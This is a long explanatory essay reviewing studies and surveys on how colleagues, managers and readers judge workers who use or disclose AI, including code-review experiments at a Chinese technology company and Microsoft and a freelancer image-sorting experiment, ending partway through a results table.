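Readers knew just as little about the employees who had other help, yet rated them better, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the lower ratings of employees who used AI. The hiring task also shows that evaluators will act on their opinions when doing so could lose them money. It does not show what they would do if they knew more about the candidates, who were still strangers to them, and the "managers" were online participants with no staff to manage.

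People may penalize workers for relying on AI even when they know the workers or have information about their accuracy. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which evaluators could see how accurate each worker had been on an earlier job, but still ranked those who relied heavily on AI lower. Wu and Jiao surveyed real coworkers and found that they also negatively judged colleagues who worked closely with AI, and saw them as dependent on it.

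The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* retells two cases in which the managers knew the employees well. Aubrey spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. When she presented it to senior leaders, her manager interrupted to say that she had built it in a minute with AI, and later admitted that the moment had counted against her in her annual review. Deepak, a developer in India, openly credited his coding agents until his managers assumed the agents had done all his good work. He thinks this delayed a promotion. Both accounts come from the employees alone, and managers can have other reasons for a lukewarm review. But the accounts describe a reputation changing over months, which a vignette cannot do.

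The same article reports a meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, which pooled 13 earlier studies covering many kinds of job. Managers consistently rated work lower once an employee admitted that a chatbot had helped. Riedl thinks that when employees don't explain how they used AI, managers assume it took the lead. He recommends that employees keep control of the core task and say exactly which parts they did. His advice agrees with the German eye-clinic experiments, in which trust recovered when the doctor formed a view before seeing the AI's suggestion.

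### Keeping quiet about it

Workers are right to expect a penalty for using AI. In the first experiment, they expected to be judged lazier, less competent and less diligent, and in the second, AI users were judged that way on all three traits, the only ones both experiments measured. It is harder to tell whether workers overestimate or underestimate the penalty. The first experiment compared AI with dashboard software and the second compared it with other help or none, so the sizes of the two penalties can't be meaningfully compared.

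The experiments suggest that some workers worry about the wrong audience. The actual penalty depended heavily on who was judging and on the task. An employee who hides AI use from a manager who uses it every day may be hiding something the manager would have counted in the employee's favour.

Many employees do not tell their employers that they use AI. In September 2026, TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* reported on a survey of 25,000 UK workers by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services. Two-thirds had used generative AI for work, and nearly a third of those users, or roughly one in five of all the workers surveyed, said their employer did not know. The figure does not show why. Some may have been getting around a ban, and others may never have been asked.

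Workers may also hide their AI use because they feel guilty about it, even if their colleagues would not mind. Employment Hero, which sells software for managing staff, found that 42% of Gen Z workers used AI without their employer's knowledge (Tilo, 2026, *How can employers ease AI guilt among employees?*). Half felt guilty about using it to produce their work, and 52% felt that they were cheating. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since employers who worry about hidden AI use may buy advice or software.

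Mizrak, Mert and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, surveyed 564 employees of consulting and other professional-service firms in Türkiye. They measured how much employees hid their AI use separately from how often they used AI. Employees hid more if they feared that using AI would make them look less competent, or if they felt anxious about disclosing it. These two fears predicted concealment better than anything else in the survey. Employees who considered their firm's official AI tools adequate hid less.

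This would be expected if the competence penalty drives people to hide their AI use, but the survey measured everything at one time. Hiding AI use can also make people afraid of being found out, so some of the fear may have come after the concealment. The first Duke experiment is better evidence about cause because the researchers chose which tool people imagined using, but it measured only what people said they would disclose.

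Requiring workers to disclose AI use can discourage them from using it. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, described engineers who stopped using AI altogether when they had to credit it, because they did not want the label on their best work. Keeping AI use private may make workers less likely to seek help from colleagues. Chow and colleagues asked 248 office and other knowledge workers to imagine using AI for various tasks and say how likely they would then be to ask a colleague for help. They were less likely to ask than after working without AI, but the drop was smaller when they imagined using it in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it.

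## Trust in people who admit using AI

Employees who hide their AI use are protecting other people's trust in them as well as their reputation for ability. Researchers usually define trust as a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to what someone else does, for instance by acting on a report you haven't checked. You can think a colleague is very able and still not want to rely on her. Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, that measured trust as the main outcome. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all of them. The people who disclosed it included supervisors, subordinates, professors and analysts, and some experiments concerned organisations such as investment funds.

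Ober reports that in one experiment, students' trust in a professor fell 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI to grade a test. Glessmer (2025), summarizing the paper, notes that the students also trusted that professor less than one who had used a teaching assistant. A teaching assistant also saves a professor a lot of grading, so avoiding work doesn't fully explain the students' lower trust. Similarly, doctors who consulted a specialist and employees who got help from a coworker were trusted more than those who used AI.

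Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after an AI disclosure, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use. These percentages are hard to compare with the effect sizes from other studies, but a later experiment allows a rough conversion. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company whose managing director had just dismissed one of their coworkers by letter. Half of them saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. The rest saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 15% lower in the first group than in the second (2.38 versus 2.81, d = 0.46). If ratings varied about as much in the earlier experiments, falls of 16% to 20% would also be medium-sized effects.

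A boss who uses AI to write a dismissal letter would probably lose more trust than one who uses it for a routine memo, because many people would expect him to find his own words for a dismissal. HR Dive, a trade publication on personnel management, describes a survey of 1,100 American professionals. They considered AI-assisted writing appropriate for a supervisor's simple messages, such as meeting reminders, but were warier of it in messages that depend on a relationship.

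### Working in the accepted way

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see the conduct as improper for the role. This differs from doubting whether a particular person is able, well-meaning and honest, which is a matter of trustworthiness. A personnel manager who lets ChatGPT shortlist job applicants may choose good candidates and mean well, yet her colleagues can still feel that this isn't how hiring is done. Three of the original thirteen experiments tested legitimacy as the cause, and their results supported it.

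The 2026 study divides legitimacy into three parts: whether the conduct is typical, whether it shows commitment to the job, and whether it is authentic. The researchers described the personnel manager's case to 130 people, and 76 had concerns about whether her conduct was socially appropriate. Those 76 then explained in writing how it might fall short on each part. ChatGPT scored each answer from 1 to 10 for each kind of concern, and the researchers checked its scoring. Typicality concerns averaged 5.63 in answers about common practice, commitment concerns averaged 6.80 in answers about doing the job properly, and authenticity concerns averaged 7.89 in answers about sincerity. The averages for concerns that a question did not ask about were all 3.4 or lower.

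The match is less impressive than it looks because the questions nearly gave away the answers. People asked how someone's conduct might fail to be "sincere" will write about sincerity. It may be more informative that 54 people had no concerns at all and so never reached those questions.

The warehouse experiment gives better evidence because it randomly assigned which participants read about ChatGPT. Those who did rated the director as less typical, less committed and less authentic, and they trusted him less. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first see the conduct as unusual, which makes them look harder at the director's effort and sincerity, and that what they conclude then lowers their trust. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish this order, because they measured the three perceptions but did not vary them. The Duke researchers' analysis of perceived laziness had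 the same weakness.

The estimates also show that such perceptions are hard to separate. When perceived commitment is analysed alone, it accounts for a 0.63-point loss of trust, which is more than the total fall of 0.43 points. Taken literally, this means that disclosure would have raised trust slightly if it had not made the director look less committed, perhaps because people valued his openness. With 94 participants, the difference may just as well be noise.

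Schilke and Reimann left ability out of the three parts because AI use could make someone look either more or less capable. In the Duke experiments, observers mostly judged AI users to be less capable. Some of the loss of trust may therefore come from doubts about competence, which a study of legitimacy doesn't measure. A supplementary experiment did measure the director's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Its results were consistent with people first doubting the legitimacy of his methods and then doubting him, but they might instead doubt his ability first and then find his methods improper.

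The part of the penalty that comes from doubts about legitimacy should fade as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann think this may happen, but they leave the question open in an article for the University of Arizona.

### Softer wordings

In the last five of their thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann looked for conditions under which disclosure might do less harm. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed what the AI produced. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

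Disclosure reduced trust even when the audience already knew about the AI. This is hard to explain if observers are simply updating their estimate of someone's ability, because an admission that tells them nothing new should not change that estimate. Doubts about legitimacy explain it more easily, since people may tolerate a practice they know about until somebody mentions it, and then start to question whether it is acceptable.

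Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, also found that saying AI had "edited" a message was no better for its credibility than saying AI had "generated" it. They showed public health messages to 1,500 American adults, giving some people one label and some the other. Both labels made the messages less credible, and "edited" did slightly worse, though the gap was well within chance.

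A fuller explanation of how AI was used may prevent some of the distrust that a one-word label causes. Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted content labelled as AI-generated largely because they assumed AI had done everything. The negative effect disappeared when Altay and Gilardi defined the label and made clear that AI had played a limited part, such as helping with a draft. That agrees with Christoph Riedl's advice to employees to say exactly which parts they did themselves. It fits less well with the failure of the proofreading disclosure, which was also fairly exact. Perhaps people believe a third party's definition but doubt a claim of "only proofreading" from someone with a reason to play down the help.

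The amount of help does matter when people compare light use with heavy use. In the survey that HR Dive describes, more than eight in ten respondents considered a supervisor sincere if the supervisor had used a little AI help with a message, but only 40% to 52% did if the supervisor had used a lot. Schilke and Reimann's participants compared some disclosed help with no disclosure, so the two findings are compatible. A writer who used AI only for proofreading is probably trusted more if they say so than if they admit to AI use in general, and trusted most, at least for now, if they don't mention it.

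When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, trust in people who admitted using AI fell less among those who liked technology and those who thought AI accurate, but it still fell. Reimann told Ober that the same was true of people who used AI frequently. In the Duke hiring experiment, by contrast, managers who often used AI preferred candidates who used it every day. Those managers were predicting who would perform best, and a person can expect an AI user to perform well but still be uneasy about relying on them.

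### Less trusted than a machine

*The transparency dilemma* reports that people trusted a person who disclosed using AI even less than they trusted an AI system doing the same task alone. Simple distrust of AI cannot explain this. If people worried only that AI makes mistakes, adding a human should raise trust or at worst leave it unchanged, because the human might catch some of the mistakes.

Glessmer quotes the explanation, which is a discount "arising from role ambiguity". When software grades a test by itself, students know what they are relying on and can ask how accurate it is. When a professor grades with AI, they don't know who decided what, or whether the professor looked at their answers. They also hold the professor to a standard that nobody applies to software, because a professor who hands over the grading seems to have neglected a duty.

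If unclear roles are the problem, clarifying them should restore trust. It did in the German eye-clinic experiments when the doctor formed a view before looking at the AI's suggestion. But disclosing that a human had reviewed the output also clarifies the roles, and it didn't restore trust. Patients in the clinic scenarios knew the order in which the doctor had worked, while people told only that a human reviewed the output don't know how long the review took.

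Trusting a program mostly means expecting it to work, while trusting a person also involves expectations about effort and honesty. Equal ratings may therefore not reflect equal confidence, and the comparison does not mean that people would choose the machine. The finding is still discouraging for anyone who hopes readers will see human involvement as a safeguard.

### Betting on an employee's report

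Samuel Meyers and Yochanan Bigman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Roman Briker of WHU, a German business school, asked people to act on their trust rather than only rate it. Their 2026 paper in *The Leadership Quarterly* reports six studies. Five were economic games in which participants decided whether to rely on another person and could gain or lose real money as a result, according to a Hebrew article by Avi Blizovsky (2026) for the science site Hayadan. The first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic advisers who assessed real work by graduate students.

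In one of the experiments, supervisors trusted an employee's report in 68% of cases when the employee had worked without AI and in 24% when the employee had used it, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. The percentages therefore show how often supervisors chose to trust a report, not how they rated it or how likely the employee was to be promoted, although Tangermann writes that AI use hurts employees' promotion prospects.

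The yes-or-no decision cannot explain all of the fall in trust from 68% to 24%, although it can exaggerate a modest change of opinion because many people who were just above the threshold for trust may drop just below it. If supervisors' confidence follows a bell curve and they trust the report whenever their confidence passes a fixed threshold, their average confidence must drop by about 1.2 standard deviations to produce this fall, which is more than twice the effect in the warehouse experiment.

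The task may explain some of the difference. A supervisor who has to bet on an unchecked report needs both the employee and the chatbot to be right. A supervisor who thinks chatbots often invent facts has a sound reason to refuse, however much they respect the employee. The game therefore measures confidence in both the chatbot and the employee, so the larger drop doesn't show that people think two or three times worse of the employee.

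The employer's policy affected how much trust fell. Blizovsky reports that trust fell even where the organisation permitted AI, but that the drop was no longer statistically significant where the organisation explicitly encouraged it. Tangermann writes that the penalty persists in workplaces that encourage AI. Both could be right, since an effect can still exist when it is too small for a study to detect. Blizovsky's account is more specific and includes a chart by Bigman on this point.

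An employer's approval of AI use may matter more for trust than familiarity with it. When Reif and her colleagues told participants that AI use was common in an employee's workplace, ratings of the employee did not improve. If the employer encourages AI use, supervisors know that the employee did what the organisation wanted, which bears directly on whether the conduct was proper. They may also infer that the employer has checked the tool, and might then trust the report more simply because they expect it to be accurate.

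### Owning up and being found out

Someone who has used AI can either disclose it or risk being exposed. Schilke told Ober that exposure could happen if, for example, someone ran the work through an AI detector. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, exposure reduced trust more than disclosure did.

Long and colleagues measured the difference for an institution. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 participants four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. The posts were genuine and, as far as the researchers knew, made without AI. One group saw no mention of AI, a second saw a statement that the CDC had not used it, and two more saw the "edited" or "generated" label. The fifth group saw the posts without a label and was then told that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for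 such posts and had chosen not to disclose it. Long and colleagues call this late disclosure, but it is clearly exposure.

On seven-point scales, an upfront label lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points. Later exposure left the CDC's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower than in the groups that saw the label from the start (d of about 0.35). It is less clear whether an upfront label hurt the agency at all. Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered its trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but later write that early disclosure had no effect on the source. The reported drop in trustworthiness is probably an average across all three groups that heard about AI. If trustworthiness stayed the same in the two early groups and fell by half a point in the exposed group, the average drop would be 0.17 points.

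On that reading, disclosing the use of AI made the message somewhat less credible but didn't hurt the CDC's reputation, whereas being found out did. Participants already knew the CDC and mostly trusted it, so they learned little about its ability from one use of AI. A longtime colleague who admits to using AI loses little trust for the same reason. A good record protects a source less against evidence of concealment, because the record itself may depend on things the source has hidden.

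The label also slightly reduced how much people learned. Long and colleagues write that participants who saw it knew 17% less of the content, but the 17% in their model is a drop in the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, so the loss is roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight. This suggests that some readers pay less attention to a text once they know that AI helped to write it.

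Denying AI use brought the CDC no significant advantage over saying nothing, and participants who saw no label did not seem to suspect AI. The denial did not seem to arouse suspicion either, although denials had done so in the emoji experiment. No one in the CDC experiment learned that a denial was false, which would presumably have done more damage than silence.

A second experiment, with 997 participants, found a similar pattern for journalism. In preliminary results from *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025), a byline crediting AI, alone or with a human, did not significantly change an article's perceived credibility, readability or usefulness. When participants learned afterwards that the outlet had concealed its use of AI, they found both the article and its source less credible. The health experiment could not have detected a similar drop in the credibility of its messages,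 because participants rated each message before they heard about the AI.

Both experiments used a strong form of exposure. The CDC group learned that the agency had decided to keep quiet, so there was no innocent explanation for its silence. A colleague who used AI and never thought to mention it might get more sympathy. The experiments also showed harm to institutions, not individuals. Schilke and Reimann found the same ordering in their own experiments, but that doesn't show that the gap is as wide for an individual author.

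Niszczota and Grützner provide tentative evidence that people give some credit for admitting AI use. Among counters who relied heavily on the language model, judges destroyed more of the bonus when the software had recorded the use than when the counters had reported it themselves. Concealment cannot explain the difference, because the counters with recorded use knew that the judges would see it. The judges may have respected admissions of heavy use, which are easy to believe because they go against the speaker's interest.

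Disclosing AI use can therefore lower trust immediately and still be better for a person's reputation than hiding it. People who disclose lose trust for using AI, and people exposed by others lose further trust for concealing it. But the loss from disclosure is certain, while exposure may never happen. If, to use invented numbers, disclosure lowered trust by 16 points out of 100 and exposure lowered it by 40, keeping quiet would lose less trust on average when the chance of exposure was below 40%, and more when it was higher. Exposure is worse than disclosure in both cases, so that fact alone isn't enough to show that people should disclose.

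A rule that requires people to disclose AI use does not remove the incentive to hide it unless someone checks compliance. Disclosure reduces trust even when it is mandatory, and people who ignore the rule usually face no consequences. Schilke and Reimann therefore recommend robust enforcement of any such rule, along with a campaign that presents AI use as a normal part of the role.

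## Code reviewers at two technology companies

Schilke and Reimann recommend a campaign to present AI use as normal, but this can restore trust only if people object less to AI once they are used to it. Two experiments in which working software engineers reviewed code offer evidence on whether they do. In code review, a routine part of the job, a colleague reads a change, comments on it, and approves it or sends it back before it goes into a program. Engineers at a large Chinese technology company thought less of a programmer who had used AI, but engineers at Microsoft apparently did not.

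### An assistant that most engineers never tried

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu investigated why so few engineers at the Chinese company used its in-house AI coding assistant. The first of three parts in their 2025 paper, *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology*, follows 28,698 full-time engineers through 2024. Çıtak (2025) recounts in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* that the company had installed the assistant on every work device and promoted it to everyone. Internal tests had shown it could raise productivity by up to 30%. After a year, only 41% of the engineers had ever used it.

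Women took up the AI tool more slowly than men. In the first month, 5% of women and 9% of men tried it, and after twelve months 31% and 43% had. Among users, the median woman sent 222 prompts and the median man 327. Engineers aged 32 or over also used it less than their younger colleagues.

In the second part, the preregistered Python experiment that Hou describes, 1,026 engineers, half of them women, reviewed code. The supposed author was a man or a woman, working with or without AI. Reviewers rated the programmer's competence 9% lower when they thought AI was involved (6.18 versus 6.80 on an 11-point scale, d = −0.31).

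The reviewers' average ratings of the code differed by no more than 0.12 points whether or not they believed AI had helped, a difference that chance could easily produce. LeadDev writes that engineers rated the supposedly AI-assisted code 9% worse, but that drop was in their ratings of the programmer. The reviewers could judge the code by reading it, but they had to guess how much of it the programmer would have managed alone, and they guessed low. When they believed that AI had helped, they credited a male programmer with 40% of the work and a female one with 35%.

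The competence penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men (d = −0.42 and −0.21). Gai said in HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* that men's ratings did not fall, but the published numbers show a drop that is probably real, though smaller than the women's. The difference between the sexes is less certain. A rough calculation from the statistics Çıtak gives suggests that a gap this wide would appear about one time in eleven even if AI use lowered men's and women's ratings equally.

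Nearly all the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. They rated programmers who used it 0.90 points less competent (d = −0.46), while adopters rated them almost no lower (d = −0.02). Men who had not adopted AI gave the largest penalty to women who had, rating them 1.79 points, or 26%, lower.

The managers in the Duke hiring experiment were split in a similar way. As in that experiment, nobody assigned the reviewers to use AI or avoid it, so it is unclear from the data whether experience with AI made the adopters lenient. They may instead have been reluctant to endorse a standard that would count against them.

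In the third part, a survey, 919 engineers rated how strongly they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability after learning they used AI. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had adopted the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Gai and her colleagues conclude that fear of the penalty discourages adoption and helps explain why women adopt the assistant less than men.

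Fear probably explains only a little of the gap in adoption between women and men. Average agreement was below 2 on a seven-point scale for both sexes (1.96 for women and 1.75 for men), so most engineers expected little or no harm. If the association between fear and adoption is entirely causal, the 0.21-point difference would account for between one and two of the gap's twelve percentage points. Engineers may have understated their fears, and the question covered only managers, but most of the gap must have other causes.

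Gai nevertheless thinks employers should not force people to disclose AI use. She told HR Reporter that those who expect the harshest judgment would avoid the tool or lie about using it. She suggested removing the "AI-generated" label or making it desirable. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre disagreed in the same article. She expects disclosure to become unnecessary eventually but thinks it is important for now.

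### A similar experiment at Microsoft

In October and November 2025, Jenna Butler and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. They reported the experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Three of the pieces contained deliberate bugs. Each of the four pieces had an invented author with a job title and a gender-neutral name and picture. Two authors were Level 1 engineers and two were principal engineers, several ranks higher.

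One author at each rank had used AI and the other had not. The engineers could learn this only from the commit message, a programmer's short note describing a change. It ended with either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." Butler and colleagues randomly assigned AI use and the pieces of code to the authors, so they could measure the effects of AI use and rank separately.

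The AI sentence changed the author's competence rating by −0.034 (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061), in units of roughly one standard deviation of the ratings. A junior title lowered the same rating by 0.178 and the rating of the code by 0.148. Reviewers found identical lines less readable and less secure under a junior engineer's name. They could reasonably expect a principal engineer to be more capable, but it is much harder to justify finding the same code less readable because of the author's rank. Neither label had a detectable effect on whether reviewers would recommend the author for a job or on how many comments they left.

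| | Chinese company | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,026 | 447 |
| Author's gender | Stated | Left ambiguous |
| AI use among engineers | 41% had tried the company's assistant | 97.8% of reviewers said they used AI to write code |
| Effect of AI use on rated competence (d) | −0.31 | About −0.04 |
| Approximate 95% interval for d | −0.43 to −0.19 | −0.14 to +0.07 |
| Preregistered | Yes | No |

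The table's d values for Microsoft come from the conversion that Butler and colleagues use to compare their result with Gai's. Elsewhere they report a d of −0.07, which is also very small.

The Microsoft result was not statistically significant, but a study of ten reviewers would probably find nothing significant either, even if all ten were biased, because its estimate would be too imprecise. The confidence interval is more useful because it shows which penalties fit the data. On Microsoft's scale, the penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28, more than twice as far from zero as the lower end of the interval. Even the smaller penalty for men there, about −0.19 on that scale, falls outside the interval. A penalty of −0.1 would be well inside it, so Butler and colleagues have good evidence that the label did much less harm in their experiment, but not that it did none.

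The intervals for the two companies also don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the different results. The cause is probably a difference in the people, the place or the experiments.

### Does normalised use remove the penalty?

Butler and colleagues think the penalty disappears under normalised use, when nearly everyone, including those who judge, uses AI routinely. The Chinese data allow a simple test. If the 2.2% of Microsoft reviewers who never used AI to write code had reacted like the Chinese non-adopters, and the other 97.8% like the adopters, the average penalty would have been a d of about −0.03. The observed value was about −0.04. The agreement is encouraging, but the Microsoft interval is wide enough to fit several other predictions.

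Widespread use of AI could reduce the penalty because admitting to something everyone does would no longer suggest that a programmer is less able. It could also reduce the penalty because reviewers who use AI themselves judge it less harshly. The results from the Chinese company favour the second explanation. Most engineers there had never tried the assistant, so admitting to using it could still have set a programmer apart, yet reviewers who had adopted it imposed no penalty. The Duke researchers similarly found that telling readers AI was common in an office did not improve their opinion of an employee who used it. If a reviewer's own experience matters most, those who never use AI may keep penalising it however many of their colleagues adopt it.

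Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among frequent AI users, which led them to expect a lasting penalty. This doesn't directly contradict the findings of Butler and colleagues, who measured perceived ability and laziness rather than trust. An engineer can think a colleague is competent and still want to check AI-assisted code more carefully, though the number of comments provided no evidence of this.

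Reviewers at Microsoft may also have overlooked the label. Butler and colleagues did not ask reviewers whether they had seen it, so they searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI. AI was mentioned in 28 of 238 responses about code with the AI label and in 7 of 236 about the rest. Some reviewers clearly noticed the label, but the feedback is not enough to tell how many. If those who noticed penalised the author as heavily as the Chinese engineers did, and the others not at all, the average penalty would fit the Microsoft interval as long as fewer than about 46% noticed. That is quite possible, since the label was one plain sentence at the end of a short note.

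The job titles were harder to miss. The instructions told reviewers that they would see each author's name, photo and role, and the questionnaire asked for the author's level after every review, but only 48.1% of the answers matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think that many engineers thought the question asked for their own estimate, since the answers correlated much more strongly with the code ratings than the actual titles did. That seems plausible. The repeated question also drew attention to rank, while nothing similar drew attention to AI, so the comparison between the two labels is less even than it looks.

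Where a label appears may therefore also matter outside the laboratory. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found that 48.8% of the policies require contributors to disclose AI use. The description of the proposed change, which a reviewer normally reads first, accounts for 64.7% of the places these policies name for the disclosure, and the commit message accounts for 26.7%. Some coding agents now add themselves to the commit message as co-authors by default, and reviewers may react differently to that than to a sentence disclosing AI assistance.

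### The wording and the workplace

The Microsoft sentence was mild, since it disclosed only AI assistance. In a 2020 experiment that Butler and colleagues cite, Huang and colleagues found that engineers rejected code changes more often when a label attributed them to a machine, which had supposedly worked alone. A label that leaves a human in charge may do less damage, although in Schilke and Reimann's experiments even disclosing that AI had only proofread the work reduced trust. Butler and colleagues say that their data do not reproduce the finding that people trust an AI user less than an AI working alone, but their experiment could not have tested this because it included no code by an AI working alone.

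Saying that no AI was used could affect reviewers as much as disclosing its use. The unaided authors at Microsoft stated in their notes that they had used no AI, rather than leaving it unmentioned. Almost everyone at the company uses AI, so this statement may look odd, old-fashioned or untrue. If reviewers thought slightly less of those authors as a result, the gap between them and the AI users would shrink, and a small penalty for using AI could go undetected.

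Microsoft had also told its staff to use AI. *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025) reports that in June 2025, less than four months before the experiment, Julia Liuson, the president of its developer division, asked managers to consider employees' AI use when judging their performance. UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025) quotes her memo, in which she called AI "core to every role and every level". Both articles rely on reporting by Business Insider. Reviewers may have given some credit to engineers who admitted using AI, since the company wanted them to use it.

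This explanation is hard to separate from normalised use, because staff whose employer demands AI are usually accustomed to it. In the experiments Blizovsky reports, the loss of trust shrank when the organisation encouraged AI but not when it only allowed it. The Chinese company also encouraged its engineers to use AI and had a team dedicated to promoting the assistant, but general promotion was evidently not enough there. Making AI use part of a performance review is a stronger form of encouragement and may have a stronger effect.

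The memo could also have affected what participants were willing to say. Each Microsoft reviewer saw both AI sentences over four reviews and could have guessed what the researchers were studying. They emailed their answers to a study coordinator. The consent form promised confidentiality, but an engineer who disliked AI had little to gain from showing it in a study run by an employer that had made AI part of the job. The Chinese engineers each saw only one version of the code, so they had less chance to notice what the experiment was comparing.

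The companies also differ in country and culture, and no one has run the same experiment in both. Gai's adoption data come from 2024 and Butler's reviews from late 2025, when coding tools were better. If reviewers were only inferring ability from the finished code, better tools should have made the penalty larger, because the code would be weaker evidence of the programmer's ability. The improvement in tools therefore cannot easily explain the smaller penalty unless it also changed how many reviewers used them or how acceptable they seemed.

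Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an AI assistant to a random half of a group of sceptical reviewers, waiting some months, and then having everyone judge the same prominently labelled code. If familiarity removes the penalty, the reviewers who received the assistant should become more lenient. Neither company's experiment did this.

Four of the seven researchers work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the answer because it sells AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot. The study was not preregistered. The researchers say that they chose their three main measures in advance, but there is no public record to check this against, and they began requiring at least one comment per review partway through the study. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but selective reporting is not an obvious explanation for the result, because the AI label had no detectable effect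 on any of the measures. Dropping the one piece of code that AI had written made no difference. A label that few people noticed is a more serious concern, because it could produce the same result even in an honest analysis.

Real code reviews do not clearly show whether reviewers penalize AI help. *On Autopilot?* (2026) compared how often open-source projects accepted changes written by people alone, by people with AI, and by AI alone. Projects accepted human-only changes most often overall, but the pattern depended on the contributor. Among contributors who had written the most code in a project, 89.7% of human-only changes were accepted, compared with 73.2% of those made with AI. Among contributors who owned none of the existing code, the order was reversed, with 78.4% of human-only changes accepted and 84.8% of those made with AI. A uniform prejudice against AI would not by itself produce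 this reversal. The changes also differed, so AI may have improved newcomers' work, or experienced contributors may have used it for riskier changes.

### Pretending to use AI

Employees whose managers reward AI use have a reason to exaggerate it. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, a workforce analytics company. In the survey, 48% admitted overstating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45% felt under pressure to use AI tools. Andrea Derler, who leads research at Visier, said exaggeration was more likely where employers had AI mandates or where workers felt that managers were judging how they engaged with AI.

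Estimates of how many workers exaggerate their AI skills vary widely. GCheck's *The Automation Anxiety Report 2026* (2026) reports that 63% of American workers have lied about or exaggerated theirs. HR Reporter's *Nearly 1 in 3 Canadians admit to exaggerating AI skills at work* cites a TD Bank report with a figure about half as high. Both figures concern claims about skill, which even a worker who uses AI every day can exaggerate. Fortune (2026) reports that 17% of workers whose employers gave them no guidance on AI pretended to use it when asked, which is closer to the opposite of hiding AI use.

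This pretense may be becoming less common. In *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that 28.3% of 2,037 working Americans surveyed by WalkMe, a software company, admitted in 2026 that they had pretended to know about AI at a meeting, compared with 45.2% a year earlier. Workers may have learned enough to stop pretending, but Lichtenberg thinks many now sincerely believe they have skills they lack. WalkMe benefits from Lichtenberg's interpretation because it sells software meant to close the gap between perceived and actual skill.

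The same survey found that 32.5% of workers had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7%. Both kinds of pretence are therefore common in the same workforce, and the same person can have reason to do both. An employee can gain by seeming fluent with AI in a meeting, because the employer wants that skill, and lose by admitting that a chatbot wrote a report, because that gives colleagues a reason to withhold credit for it.

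Exaggeration also complicates the evidence from Microsoft. The 97.8% figure is self-reported, whereas the Chinese company's 41% comes from usage records. If some Microsoft engineers overstated their use to look cooperative, the group was less accustomed to AI than it appeared. Even then, the two workforces were probably not similar, since 55% of the Microsoft engineers said they often or always used AI to generate code. The Microsoft engineers were also very comfortable with others knowing they used AI (6.17 on a seven-point scale), but somewhat less eager for their managers and colleagues to know.

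## Freelancers: less AI use when watched, less pay when it is known

*Barriers to AI Adoption*, by David Almog of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, describes a preregistered field experiment on whether workers use AI differently when someone is watching. Surveys cannot show this because they record only what workers say, whereas the experiment recorded what they did. It tested for image concerns, the wish to be seen favourably by others, which can change people's behaviour even to their own disadvantage. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, for a half-hour job that paid $10. All lived in the United States and had done similar work before, and 81% had earned more than $100 on the site. One later withdrew their data.

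### Fifty blurred images

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The worker first chose a category, and then saw an AI model's recommendation. If the two differed, she could keep her answer or switch to the AI's, but she could not pick a third. Almog told all the workers that the model was right 85% of the time, and that it might do well on images people find hard but miss some that look easy. Because workers answered before seeing the recommendation, he could count how often they switched to the AI's answer.

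The workers knew that about 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. A human-resources specialist, whom Almog also hired on Upwork, would score all the workers to help decide who got one. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups. He told the first group that the specialist would see only the percentage of each worker's final answers that were right. He told the second group that she would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. He told the third group the same thing as the second, and added that the specialist had been assured that all the candidates had a good record on Upwork.

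All three groups knew that the specialist had to predict who would be most accurate at the same task, with the same AI help. They had no obvious reason to hide their switching, because this employer wanted someone who sorts images well with AI.

The second and third groups behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

| | Switching hidden from the specialist | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
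| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
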